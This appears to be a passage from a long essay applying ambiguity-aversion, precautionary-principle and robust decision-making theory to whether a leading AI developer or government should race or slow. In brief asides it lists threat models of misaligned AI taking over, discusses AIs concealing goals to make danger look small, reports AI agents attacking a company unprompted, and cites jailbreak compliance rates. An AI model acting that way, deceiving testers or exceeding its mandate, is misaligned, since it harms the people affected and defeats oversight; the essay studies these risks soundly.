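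Both options do worst when the hazard and the chance of a short lead are at the top of their ranges. The leader therefore chooses as if it were certain of those two values, and it can put them into the break-even formula. If the hazard could be as high as 60%, the leader should race if the chance of a short lead could be above 64%, and otherwise slow. The bottom of each range has no effect, so a leader that puts the hazard between 1% and 60% makes the same choice as one that puts it at exactly 60%.

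Minimax regret does take account of the bottom of the range. When the chance of a short lead was between 30% and 50%, it favored racing at hazards below 39%, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favored racing at any hazard below 47%.

### When aversion changes the choice

The table shows which option each doubt favours, but it doesn't show that ambiguity aversion changes the choice, because a leader that took the midpoint of each range and maximized expected value would choose the same option in all four rows. The effect of ambiguity aversion is easier to see when the two options are close.

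Suppose the leader is sure that the hazard is 20%, and its best estimate of the chance of a short lead is 10%. Slowing is worth 83.4 and racing 80, so it should slow. Now suppose it admits that the 10% could be anything from 0 to 20%. Its best estimate hasn't changed, but slowing is worth only 76.8 in the worst case, while racing is still worth 80, so an ambiguity-averse leader should race.

Doubt about the hazard can instead favour slowing. If the chance of a short lead is exactly 10% and the hazard is 15%, racing is worth 85 and slowing about 83.6, so the leader should race. If the hazard could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, racing is worth at least 75 and slowing at least 83.3, so an ambiguity-averse leader should slow.

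Doubt about whether a slowdown would work also weakens the case for slowing. With a 10% chance of a short lead and a hazard of up to 60%, slowing easily beats racing if it removes all the danger. If the risk left after a slowdown could be above 52%, racing has the higher guarantee. A remaining risk that high would mean months of safety work had achieved almost nothing, but a leader can't easily rule this out while the productivity of safety research remains unmeasured.

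In climate economics, too, the effect of caution can depend on what is uncertain. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews work on the social cost of carbon, which measures the future damage from emitting a little more. When long-run economic growth is uncertain, greater risk aversion can raise or lower this cost, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption between periods. When the uncertainty is about tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, greater risk aversion always raises the cost in the benchmark examples. These results concern aversion to risks with known probabilities, so they are a parallel to the leader's case and not direct evidence about ambiguity.

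### Less extreme versions of the rule

Scoring an option entirely by its worst probability is harsh, and Ellsberg had already proposed a compromise. The decision maker combines its best estimate with the worst case, giving the best estimate a weight ρ that reflects its confidence:

score = ρ × best-estimate payoff + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected payoff

In the example where doubt about the lead made the leader race, slowing scores 83.4 on the best estimate and 76.8 at worst. Racing scores 80, so slowing is better if ρ is above 0.48. A leader with even moderate confidence in its estimate should therefore slow.

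Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey many other models. In the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, the decision maker also judges how likely each set of probabilities is to be right. The decision maker works out the expected payoff under each set, applies a function φ that gives low results extra weight, and averages the results using those judgments. Suppose the leader thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. Racing is then worth 95 or 75, an average of 85. If φ is a logarithm, racing's score falls only to 84.4, which still beats slowing. A more averse leader would use a more sharply curved φ and might slow. The smooth model avoids sudden jumps, but a leader that couldn't justify the original probabilities must also judge how likely each set of them is to be right.

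In Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control, the decision maker starts from a single best-guess model that it doesn't fully trust. It imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt it, but who incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the best guess. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which is small when the two models are hard to tell apart using data. Suppose the best guess is a 15% chance of the hazard and a 10% chance of a short lead, which makes racing slightly better, and the penalty has a weight of 50. Against racing, the opponent raises the hazard to 57%. After adding back the penalty, racing scores 66 and slowing 78, so the leader should slow. If the opponent could change only the estimate of the lead, racing would still score 85 and the leader should race.

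### Changing plans and refusing information

Several economists doubt that people should be averse to ambiguity at all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only when a person chooses once. If information arrives between decisions, the same preferences lead to behavior that, in their view, anyone would find embarrassing.

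Their examples use urns, but the AI leader can have the same trouble. Suppose it is sure that the hazard is 20% and the chance of a short lead is 30%, so racing is worth 80 and slowing 70.2. Someone offers it a free safety test that comes back positive half the time. Some experts think every dangerous system would test positive, and others think none would.

If every dangerous system tests positive, a positive result raises the hazard to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40%, and a negative result lowers it to 0. If no dangerous system tests positive, the figures are reversed. So after *either* result, the hazard could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Racing then guarantees 60 and slowing guarantees 68.4, so an ambiguity-averse leader should slow.

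Before the test, the leader wants to race, but it knows that it will slow once it sees the result, whatever the result is. If it thinks ahead, it will refuse the free test so that it can keep racing. A leader that maximized expected value might find the test useless, but it would never have a reason to refuse it.

A leader that doesn't think ahead might lose a point preparing to race, take the test and then slow. It would end up one point worse off in every state than if it had slowed from the start, so its behavior is dominated.

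The leader could instead hold itself to its original plan. To justify racing after the test, it would have to discard every probability that puts the hazard above 31%, whichever result came back. Some theorists have proposed updating this way, keeping only the probabilities that support the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should depend on evidence, not on plans. Their objection seems decisive in an AI race, where critics fear that a leader would throw out the more alarming readings of a safety test because it had already decided to race.

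Holding to a plan can also make past spending affect later choices. In one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. A person can pay 3 points for a prize of 10 if a ball drawn from it is yellow. They then learn that it isn't yellow and bet on black or red. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, someone who paid would plan to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. Someone who hadn't paid because the price was too high would bet on black. Both have the same information about the ball, and the later bet can't recover the payment.

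Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person who turns down information isn't averse to it. If the leader could commit in advance to any plan, it would have no reason to refuse the test. It refuses because taking the test also leaves the decision to its later self, who will choose differently, so it weighs the value of information against the value of commitment. People make a similar trade-off when they throw away their cigarettes to keep themselves from smoking later.

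According to Siniscalchi, a theory of choice can fully keep only two of three attractive features: it can represent any attitude to ambiguity, people carry out their plans, and people judge each choice only by what can still happen. Siniscalchi agrees that choosing a dominated plan is irrational, but if someone has reflected on their other preferences and is still happy with them, a theorist's embarrassment at those preferences shows only what the theorist prefers.

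This is a good defense of a private person betting on urns, but a weaker one for a government, which has to justify its decisions to people who don't share its attitudes and will bear the consequences. A government could consistently say that it declined the test because the test would have made it slow down, but few citizens would accept that reason.

### Whether one arbitrary number is better

Even if ambiguity aversion leads to strange behavior, a leader that rejects it still needs to get a probability from somewhere. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, consider a US administration deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about how far the program has progressed. They argue that if a 90% chance of a working weapon within a year would justify war and a 20% chance would not,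 the administration can't rationally pick 90% and act as if it knew that number.

The administration could treat peace as the default and go to war only with good reason, or it could judge each option by its worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that the first approach favours the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that some problems may have no perfectly rational answer, because a rational person wants beliefs that are both consistent with one another and supported by evidence. Savage's axioms cover only consistency, so someone could satisfy all of them while being certain that smoking is harmless.

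The nuclear example resembles the AI leader's problem, since both governments are unsure how far a rival has got. But the AI leader's default is less obvious. It could be racing, which continues what the leader is already doing, or slowing, which avoids imposing a new danger on everyone.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that ambiguity aversion is hard to defend but thinks people should still respond to ambiguity, by avoiding choices that depend on an arbitrary probability. He imagines a man who faces Pascal's wager with more than 20 rival gods, each offering paradise to its own followers. Given the payoffs in the example, the man should adopt a faith only if he thinks its god has at least a 5% chance of existing. He has no more evidence for one god than for another, and he can't give all of them 5%, because the total would be above 100%. So he has no good reason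 to adopt any of the faiths.

A leader that wants to race because it can't rule out a secret Chinese project should check whether it has given the same weight to every other scenario with equally little evidence, including those in which racing is fatal.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people avoid the unknown urn out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can change the odds, so avoiding such bets is sensible. People carry this habit into an experiment where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this view, caution about unknown probabilities makes sense when there is a better-informed opponent, and is otherwise a mistake.

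An AI leader does have such an opponent when it estimates its lead. The rival knows how advanced its own models are, and it can hide them or steal the leader's. So this argument seems to support pessimism about the lead, which on its own would favor racing. It may also support pessimism about the hazard, if Kokotajlo is right to worry about AIs that conceal their goals. The system the leader is testing would then be an opponent too, because it would know more than the leader and have a reason to make the danger look small.

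### Who sets the ranges

Only the top of each range affects the choice, so whoever decides which probabilities count as possible may also decide whether the leader races. Adding another expert's estimate can raise the top of a range but never lower it.

Officials who want to race and officials who want to slow can each change what the government should do by adding a more pessimistic adviser. Suppose the current advisers put the hazard at up to 60% and the chance of a short lead at up to 50%, so that the government should slow. If an official who wants to race adds an adviser who puts the chance of a short lead at 80%, the government should race. If an official who wants to slow then adds an adviser who puts the hazard at 80%, slowing guarantees 22.8 and racing guarantees 20, so the government should slow again.

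Experts can disagree widely even when they have plenty of data. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk, all based on large numbers of past patients, and got answers ranging from 25% to 53%. Estimates of the hazard from AI are not based on such records, so there is less reason to expect them to agree and no obvious test for deciding which to exclude.

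Gilboa and colleagues do require at least that a belief not contradict the available data or sound reasoning from it. That standard is more useful for the lead than for the hazard. For a six-week slowdown by the US government, an 80% chance of being overtaken by China would contradict most published estimates, so the government could disregard it. An 80% chance of being overtaken would be reasonable for a single company planning a six-month pause, because its American competitors are so close. No comparable evidence rules out a hazard of 60%. If both accept that figure as possible, an ambiguity-averse government should slow down for the six weeks, while an ambiguity-averse company should keep racing.

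A range of probabilities also doesn't cover states that the leader has left out. Dominitz and Manski point out that theories with many sets of probabilities apply all of them to the same fixed list of states. A leader could allow for every hazard from 0 to 100% and still leave a case out of its table, such as a rival that catches up and then chooses to slow down.

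## The objection that precaution recommends both racing and slowing

An official who adds a pessimistic estimate of the lead and one who adds a pessimistic estimate of the hazard can both claim to be cautious. Critics of the precautionary principle, a rule best known from environmental policy, say that it supports both claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the principle as "better safe than sorry" and quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

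Applied to an AI leader, the objection is:

1. If an option threatens serious harm, the leader should avoid it, even without proof that the harm will occur.
2. Being overtaken would be a serious harm, and slowing threatens it.
3. Loss of control would be a serious harm, and racing threatens it.
4. Racing is the precaution against being overtaken and slowing is the precaution against loss of control, so each precaution makes the other threat worse.
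5. The leader must therefore avoid both options. If it may choose which threat to guard against, it can justify either.

Weakening the first premise removes the contradiction, but the principle then no longer tells the leader what to do. Under the Rio wording, uncertainty is no reason for the leader to dismiss either the hazard or a close rival. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection, which holds that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong versions are incoherent. Steel thinks the principle can survive the objection, but finds most of the usual replies inadequate.

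### Where the objection comes from

A similar problem arose earlier in the debate over nuclear power. Elster (1979), in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power*, applied maximin to the choice between nuclear and fossil power. Nuclear power's worst case is worse, so maximin favors fossil power. But a planner who thinks burning fossil fuels could cause catastrophic warming might rank the worst cases the other way round, and maximin would then favor nuclear power.

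The philosopher Neil Manson made the general point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), comparing the principle to Pascal's wager. Just as the wager fails once there are rival gods, the possibility of a catastrophe isn't enough to require a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't cause a catastrophe too. No AI leader knows that slowing won't cause one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the objection famous, rejected the strong form of the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because "it leads in no direction at all". Every step creates some risk, and so does doing nothing. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the objection with climate change. Failing to cut emissions will probably contribute to many deaths, but cutting them might cause economic changes that make many people worse off, so the principle prohibits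 both.

If the principle prohibits everything, it is puzzling that people find it helpful. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, observes that different cultures focus on very different risks, often because of social influence and peer pressure. A group that worries about only one threat won't notice that the principle contradicts itself. This seems to describe some of the AI debate, in which one side rarely mentions loss of control and the other rarely mentions China.

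In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains that Peterson showed that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, not that precautions against different risks contradict each other.

The proof uses a very modest version of the principle. It applies when two options could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes and neither risk is negligible. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to such an outcome, the decision maker should prefer the other. An AI leader could follow this rule without contradiction. If it thought a rival's dominance was exactly as bad as loss of control, and thought slowing was much more likely than racing to lead to one of them, it should race.

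The conflict comes mainly from a condition that Peterson calls Archimedes, which says that if the non-fatal outcomes get worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Suppose a leader can lower its chance of losing control by accepting a longer delay. Archimedes implies that, for some size of reduction, the leader should be indifferent between the fast plan and the safer one, but the precautionary rule implies that it should strictly prefer the safer plan, so it can't satisfy both.

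Boyer-Kassem rejects Archimedes because we call an outcome fatal when ordinary benefits can't make up for it. He also criticizes Peterson's version of the principle for considering only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In an AI race, if racing could lead to five different catastrophes with a 10% chance each, and slowing to one with a 20% chance, the rule would favor racing. Peterson defended the proof in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), but Boyer-Kassem wasn't persuaded (*The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, 2017).

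Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, this means preferring false alarms to missed dangers and considering the views of all the experts. But a leader can have false alarms about its rival as well as about its own AI, so the rule about beliefs supports both racing and slowing, just as the rule about actions does.

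### Both fears in the AI debate

Anthropic has published both arguments. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may remove that limit. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months while they still can. This is a precautionary argument for staying ahead, although Anthropic also warns that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety measures.

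In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing down. He expressed both fears: not building AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and governments, so Amodei doesn't expect one leader to do most of the slowing alone.

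Others emphasize only one of the fears. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a common view among officials and AI companies that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. Abiri summarizes this view as "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it fails by its own standard, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to keep the lead.

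Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match the best humans at every cognitive task) isn't in any country's interest. They list five ways it could end in catastrophe:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- Someone uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
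- Rapid disruptions add up until society collapses.
- People gradually hand control to AI systems that each do what they are told.

Solving alignment would directly prevent only the first. A leader that races because it trusts its alignment research would still face the other four.

### Ranking the catastrophes

If one catastrophe is much worse than the other, the leader could guard against the worse one first. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung take roughly this approach in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI, and think losing control could be "far worse" because it might end in human extinction.

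A supporter of racing can answer that a rival's dominance might also be permanent. Soldiers and police can't bring down a regime by refusing to obey if it no longer needs them. That makes permanent tyranny a serious possibility, and some people would rather risk extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the same preference.

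But the argument for permanence is weaker if the competition has no finish line, because a leader that falls behind can then catch up again. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and says that calling it a race can wrongly suggest a finish line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a narrow win would let anyone dominate the world. The winner might need to be many levels of capability ahead, and the loser could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. If they are right, the leader gains less by winning and loses less by being overtaken, which favors slowing. Rendall and colleagues point out that a US monopoly on superintelligence might also bring tyranny by empowering a dictator at home.

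The racer's better answer is that the rival may lose control too. Slowing can raise the chance of losing control if the rival is more careless than the leader. The four-state example rules this out by making full speed equally dangerous for everyone.

Let *h* be the hazard if the leader races, *k* the hazard if the rival overtakes it, *q* the chance that the lead is short, and *r* the risk that remains after a slowdown that fits within the lead. If the leader slows, the total chance of loss of control is

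*qk* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Racing is safer, even for someone who cares only about loss of control, if this is higher than *h*. That happens when

*k* > [*h* − (1 − *q*)*r*] / *q*

The table shows how dangerous the rival would have to be if the hazard from the leader's own racing is 20%.

| Chance of a short lead | Slowdown removes all the danger | Slowdown leaves a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Racing is never safer | Racing is never safer |
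| 30% | Above 67% | Above 43% |
| 50% | Above 40% | Above 30% |

Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests measure whether a model will help a criminal, not whether it will escape human control, so they don't show that the hazard from a Chinese lab is two or three times as high.

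If the chance of a short lead is 10%, giving priority to avoiding loss of control therefore favors slowing in both columns of the table, however reckless the rival is. At 30% or 50%, racing is safer if the rival is reckless enough, so the choice depends on how the two developers compare, which nobody has assessed well. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction has a separate, moral reason to race, which better safety data from China wouldn't change.

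### Requiring the threat to be plausible

Many defenders of precaution would ignore far-fetched threats. The philosopher David Resnik's version, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". A threat counts as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, even if it is very unlikely.

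Steel objects that a threshold doesn't help if the precaution's own harmful effects also pass it. Being overtaken and losing control both seem to pass Resnik's test. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked a company that nobody told them to attack. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

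Racers sometimes apply the threshold only to loss of control. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger.

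To dominate the world through AI, a rival would need systems far more capable than today's, so a racer who dismisses such systems as science fiction also has to dismiss much of the threat from the rival. This doesn't make an AI takeover as plausible as domination by a rival, because AI could be powerful enough to conquer and still do what it is told. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover might make deliberate misuse more likely.

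A threshold is more useful for judging a particular slowdown than the race as a whole. For a six-week national slowdown, the threat of being overtaken by China doesn't meet the threshold unless the leader has evidence of a theft or a hidden project. The hazard still meets it, so the leader should slow. For a 15-month slowdown, both threats meet the threshold, so it favors neither option. In both cases, the result depends on the size of the lead.

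The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging precautions by the danger that is salient in context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though antibiotics can promote resistant bacteria, because resistance isn't the salient danger in that context. Steel finds no justification for ignoring plausible harms such as resistance, and an AI race shows why. The salient danger is a foreign rival in a defense ministry and loss of control in an AI safety institute. The ministry could recommend racing as a precaution and the institute could recommend slowing, and their government would still have to choose between them.

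### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel's solution starts from the idea that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, and splits proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. A version of the precautionary principle specifies how much evidence is necessary, how bad the harm must be and what to do about it. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

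Suppose the leader's precautionary principle rules out any option that could possibly end in catastrophe. It then rules out slowing, because a rival could possibly be close, and it rules out racing too. If the principle instead requires some scientific evidence of the danger, it permits a six-week national slowdown. It still rules out racing as a precaution against China, because there is some evidence that full speed is dangerous. If the slowdown would last 15 months, this version also rules out both racing and slowing.

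Steel accepts that the principle will sometimes fail to justify an option, and uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate the test. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war, nobody can justify the war as a precaution. This doesn't prove that the war is wrong, since there might be other reasons for it. Likewise, a government would need an argument other than precaution whether it planned a 15-month pause or refused to pause.

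An advocate of racing could look for a version of the precautionary principle that favors racing, such as one that counts only measured dangers. Researchers have measured the gap with China, but nobody has measured the hazard, so this version would support racing but not slowing. In Steel's view, the most basic part of the principle is that uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for inaction against serious threats, which rules out versions that demand too much proof. But it also prevents advocates of slowing from demanding proof that China is close.

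The consistency test works differently for a company. If Anthropic paused alone for six months, the competitor most likely to overtake it would be American. That isn't the outcome Anthropic describes as a grave threat, so fear of authoritarian rule gives it little reason to race against OpenAI. The pause might pass the test and still achieve almost nothing, because the competitor would keep developing at full speed.

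Steel's test also exposes a weakness in the objection's fourth premise, which considers only racing and slowing. Some precautions against one threat don't make the other worse:

- Better security for model weights protects the lead, and it also makes it harder for a reckless developer to steal a dangerous model.
- Outside evaluators with access like that of employees could detect dangerous behavior without necessarily delaying development.
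- Sharing safety research with a rival lowers the chance that it loses control. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Efficiency is a reason to take these steps first, because none requires the leader to give up much of its lead. Tighter export controls, which Anthropic recommends, are a harder case. They could lengthen the American lead and make slowing safer, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat efforts to slow competitors as part of racing, and China might respond by racing harder. After taking all the precautions that require little sacrifice, the leader still has to choose its speed, though it may have a longer lead to use up by slowing.

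### Gardiner's narrower rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by limiting when the principle applies. He defends maximin as the core of precaution, but only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. In Steel's summary, the leader should take a precaution if it knows nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe.

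Slowing meets these conditions if the lead is secure and the safety work is sure to succeed. Racing can't meet them while loss of control is a realistic threat, because it doesn't guarantee that the leader avoids catastrophe. A leader convinced its AI would stay under control could use the rule to justify racing, since racing would then prevent tyranny with no downside. Otherwise, the rule either favors slowing or doesn't apply.

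That asymmetry helps the case for slowing less than it seems to. Steel points out that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy, so several rules that normally disagree would all choose the precaution. Someone with a secure lead and a reliable way to prevent catastrophe that sacrifices little hardly needs a principle to make the choice. Real leaders want to know what to do when their lead is uncertain and the safety work might fail, and Gardiner's core case provides no guidance for extending it to those conditions.

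Even people who defend precaution disagree about those harder cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, but it would make the water somewhat harmful to land animals. The lake's death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5.

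Adding the chemical could leave a dead lake and harmed animals, an outcome valued at −17, so maximin favors doing nothing. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, which occurs if the lake dies when the chemical would have saved it. Adding the chemical has a maximum regret of 5, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, so he would not add it. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by taking a precaution.

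An AI leader faces a similar choice if its slowdown might fail. It could delay new medicines for a year and then lose control of its AI anyway, which is worse than losing control without the delay. If that is the worst case, Hansson's reading would favor racing, even though most people would call slowing the cautious option.

### Preferring the reversible mistake

The Rio wording singles out "serious or irreversible" damage, which suggests the leader could break the deadlock another way, by preferring the mistake it has a better chance of correcting. Loss of control is irreversible by definition, while being overtaken is irreversible only if the rival can prevent the leader from ever catching up. Parrack expects the United States could regain a lost lead, and Abiri's evidence that capabilities spread within months also suggests no one keeps a lead for long. If they are right, the leader should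 slow.

Advocates of racing cite the possibility of permanent dominance, and they also make an argument about timing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard now so that it could "cash in" part of its lead later, when safety work matters most. On this view, a leader that races early keeps more options than one that slows early, because a month of lead used in 2026 isn't available in 2028.

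This is a reasonable argument for building a lead, but it works only if the leader eventually uses that lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment. They also question the assumption that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a technical reason for doubt. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long.

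The leader must also recognize when to stop. Amodei thinks AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026 because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. If he is right, a leader that plans to race until the danger is obvious may then have very little time to stop before it is too late.

A preference for reversible mistakes favors slowing if a rival's lead would be temporary. If the rival's lead would be permanent, neither mistake is reversible and the preference doesn't favor either choice. Aschenbrenner's argument could justify racing for a while, but only if the leader can say in advance what would make it slow down and others have some reason to believe it.

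### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The remaining reply is moral. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, which is why they think murdering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. A leader that races and loses control of its AI has caused the catastrophe, while one that slows and lets a rival dominate has failed to prevent what the rival did. If the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, the leader should slow.

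Steel rejects this reply as a general defense of precaution, because regulating is itself an action. A government that bans a chemical causes whatever harm the ban does, and it acts mainly from a duty to protect people. The same is true of a government that orders AI companies to slow down. A company that chooses to pause is only refraining from something dangerous, so the moral argument for slowing is stronger for a company than for a government.

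Advocates of racing can add that governments, unlike private companies, have a special duty to protect their citizens from foreign domination. But a government that races also puts everyone else at risk, including people who have no say in the decision and would gain little from its victory. Its duty to its own citizens doesn't obviously permit imposing that risk on others.

The reply is hardest to accept when the rival is more dangerous than the leader. Suppose the leader would have a 20% chance of losing control if it raced. If it slows, its own safety work is sure to succeed, but there is a 50% chance that a rival overtakes it, and the rival would then have a 50% chance of losing control. Slowing therefore carries a 25% risk of disaster. A leader that refuses to race because it must not cause the disaster itself accepts a risk to everyone that is 5 percentage points higher. Someone who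 thinks responsibility matters that much can still defend slowing, even though it is the riskier choice in this case.

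## Robust decision-making and plans that can be reversed

A leader can change its plan as events unfold. It can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, or it can race and stop when it sees danger. The four-state example includes no such plans, and the rules applied to it so far only compare the options already listed. Robust decision-making is a method for finding plans that can change.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed robust decision-making for policies whose effects last for decades. They use computers to search for futures in which a plan would do much worse than the alternatives, rather than predicting the future.

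### How the method works

A small version for an AI leader, with invented numbers, might go like this:

1. Frame the problem by listing what the leader can do, what it can't control, how it will judge the results and how these are connected. Here it chooses how long to pause, without knowing how long its lead is or how much time the safety work needs. A plan works if the leader finishes the safety work before its rival overtakes it.
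2. Propose some plans. The leader could race, pause for three months or pause for six.
3. Run every plan through many futures. Suppose the lead could be any whole number of months from 1 to 12, and the safety work could take 0, 3, 6 or 12 months. That makes 48 futures.
4. Find the conditions under which each plan fails.
5. Use the failures to design a better plan, and run that one too.
6. Show the decision makers which trade-offs remain.

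| Plan | Futures in which it works | Fails because the lead runs out | Fails because the safety work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Pause for 3 months | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Pause for 6 months | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Pause until the work is done or the rival is close | 27 | 0 | 21 |

The two fixed pauses work equally often, but the shorter one fails mostly because the safety work is unfinished and the longer one mostly because the lead runs out. This is a reason to consider the flexible plan in the last row, which works in every future where at least one of the other plans does. In the remaining 21 futures, the safety work takes at least as long as the lead lasts, so no pause would help. An analyst would then go back to the first step and look for other things the leader could do, such as lengthening its lead or making a deal with its rival.

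Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the 21st century, using a simple computer model of a rich North and a poorer South. No fixed policy was robust. A plan that stopped emissions per unit of GDP from rising after 2010 did better, but a computer search then found futures in which cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. In the worst of these futures, sticking to the target wrecked the South's economy.

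So they revised the plan into one they called Safety Valve, which relaxes the target whenever the yearly cost would exceed 1% of GDP. It did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In its worst case, the target was expensive but necessary, so relaxing it let pollution grow until epidemics devastated the population.

They then found that each of the 51 bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before a different plan was better. The 51 would then have a combined probability of almost a fifth. An analyst using expected value would normally start by asking experts for probabilities, but Lempert and colleagues leave probabilities to the end and ask only about those that could change the choice. An AI leader can do the same with the break-even probability of a short lead, the point at which its best choice changes.

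### Counting the states in which a plan is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for an option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one. A robust plan meets that standard in many futures. The simplest way to apply this to the four-state example is to set a minimum score and count the states in which each option reaches it.

| Minimum acceptable score | States in which racing passes | States in which slowing passes | Choice |
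|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 3 | Slow |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 95 | 2 | 0 | Race |

A leader that requires at least 25 points accepts a rival's safe win, which scores 30. If it requires 95, even its own safe win counts as a failure when it comes late. Few people would defend a threshold of 95, but a leader that wanted to race could adopt it without mentioning the hazard.

Lempert and colleagues define robustness by regret, which gives the leader a different threshold to set, the largest regret it will accept. If that limit is 75, slowing stays within it in all four states and racing in three. If the limit is 5, racing stays within it in three states and slowing in two. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance in this literature on how small a regret has to be, and presume that decision makers must choose their own limit.

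### A slowdown that the leader can cut short

In the work of Lempert and colleagues, most of the robustness comes from adaptive plans, which change as new information comes in. Such a plan needs signposts, the observations that the leader tracks to see whether it should change course, and triggers, the levels at which it will do so. For an AI leader, a signpost might be the gap in test scores between its models and its rival's, measured in months, and the trigger might be a gap of four months.

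Suppose the leader slows and watches its rival. If its lead is short, it notices in time with probability *m*, goes back to full speed and wins late, for a score of 90. Otherwise the rival overtakes it. In state 3, where the lead is short and full speed is safe, the plan is worth

90*m* + 30(1 − *m*) = 30 + 60*m*

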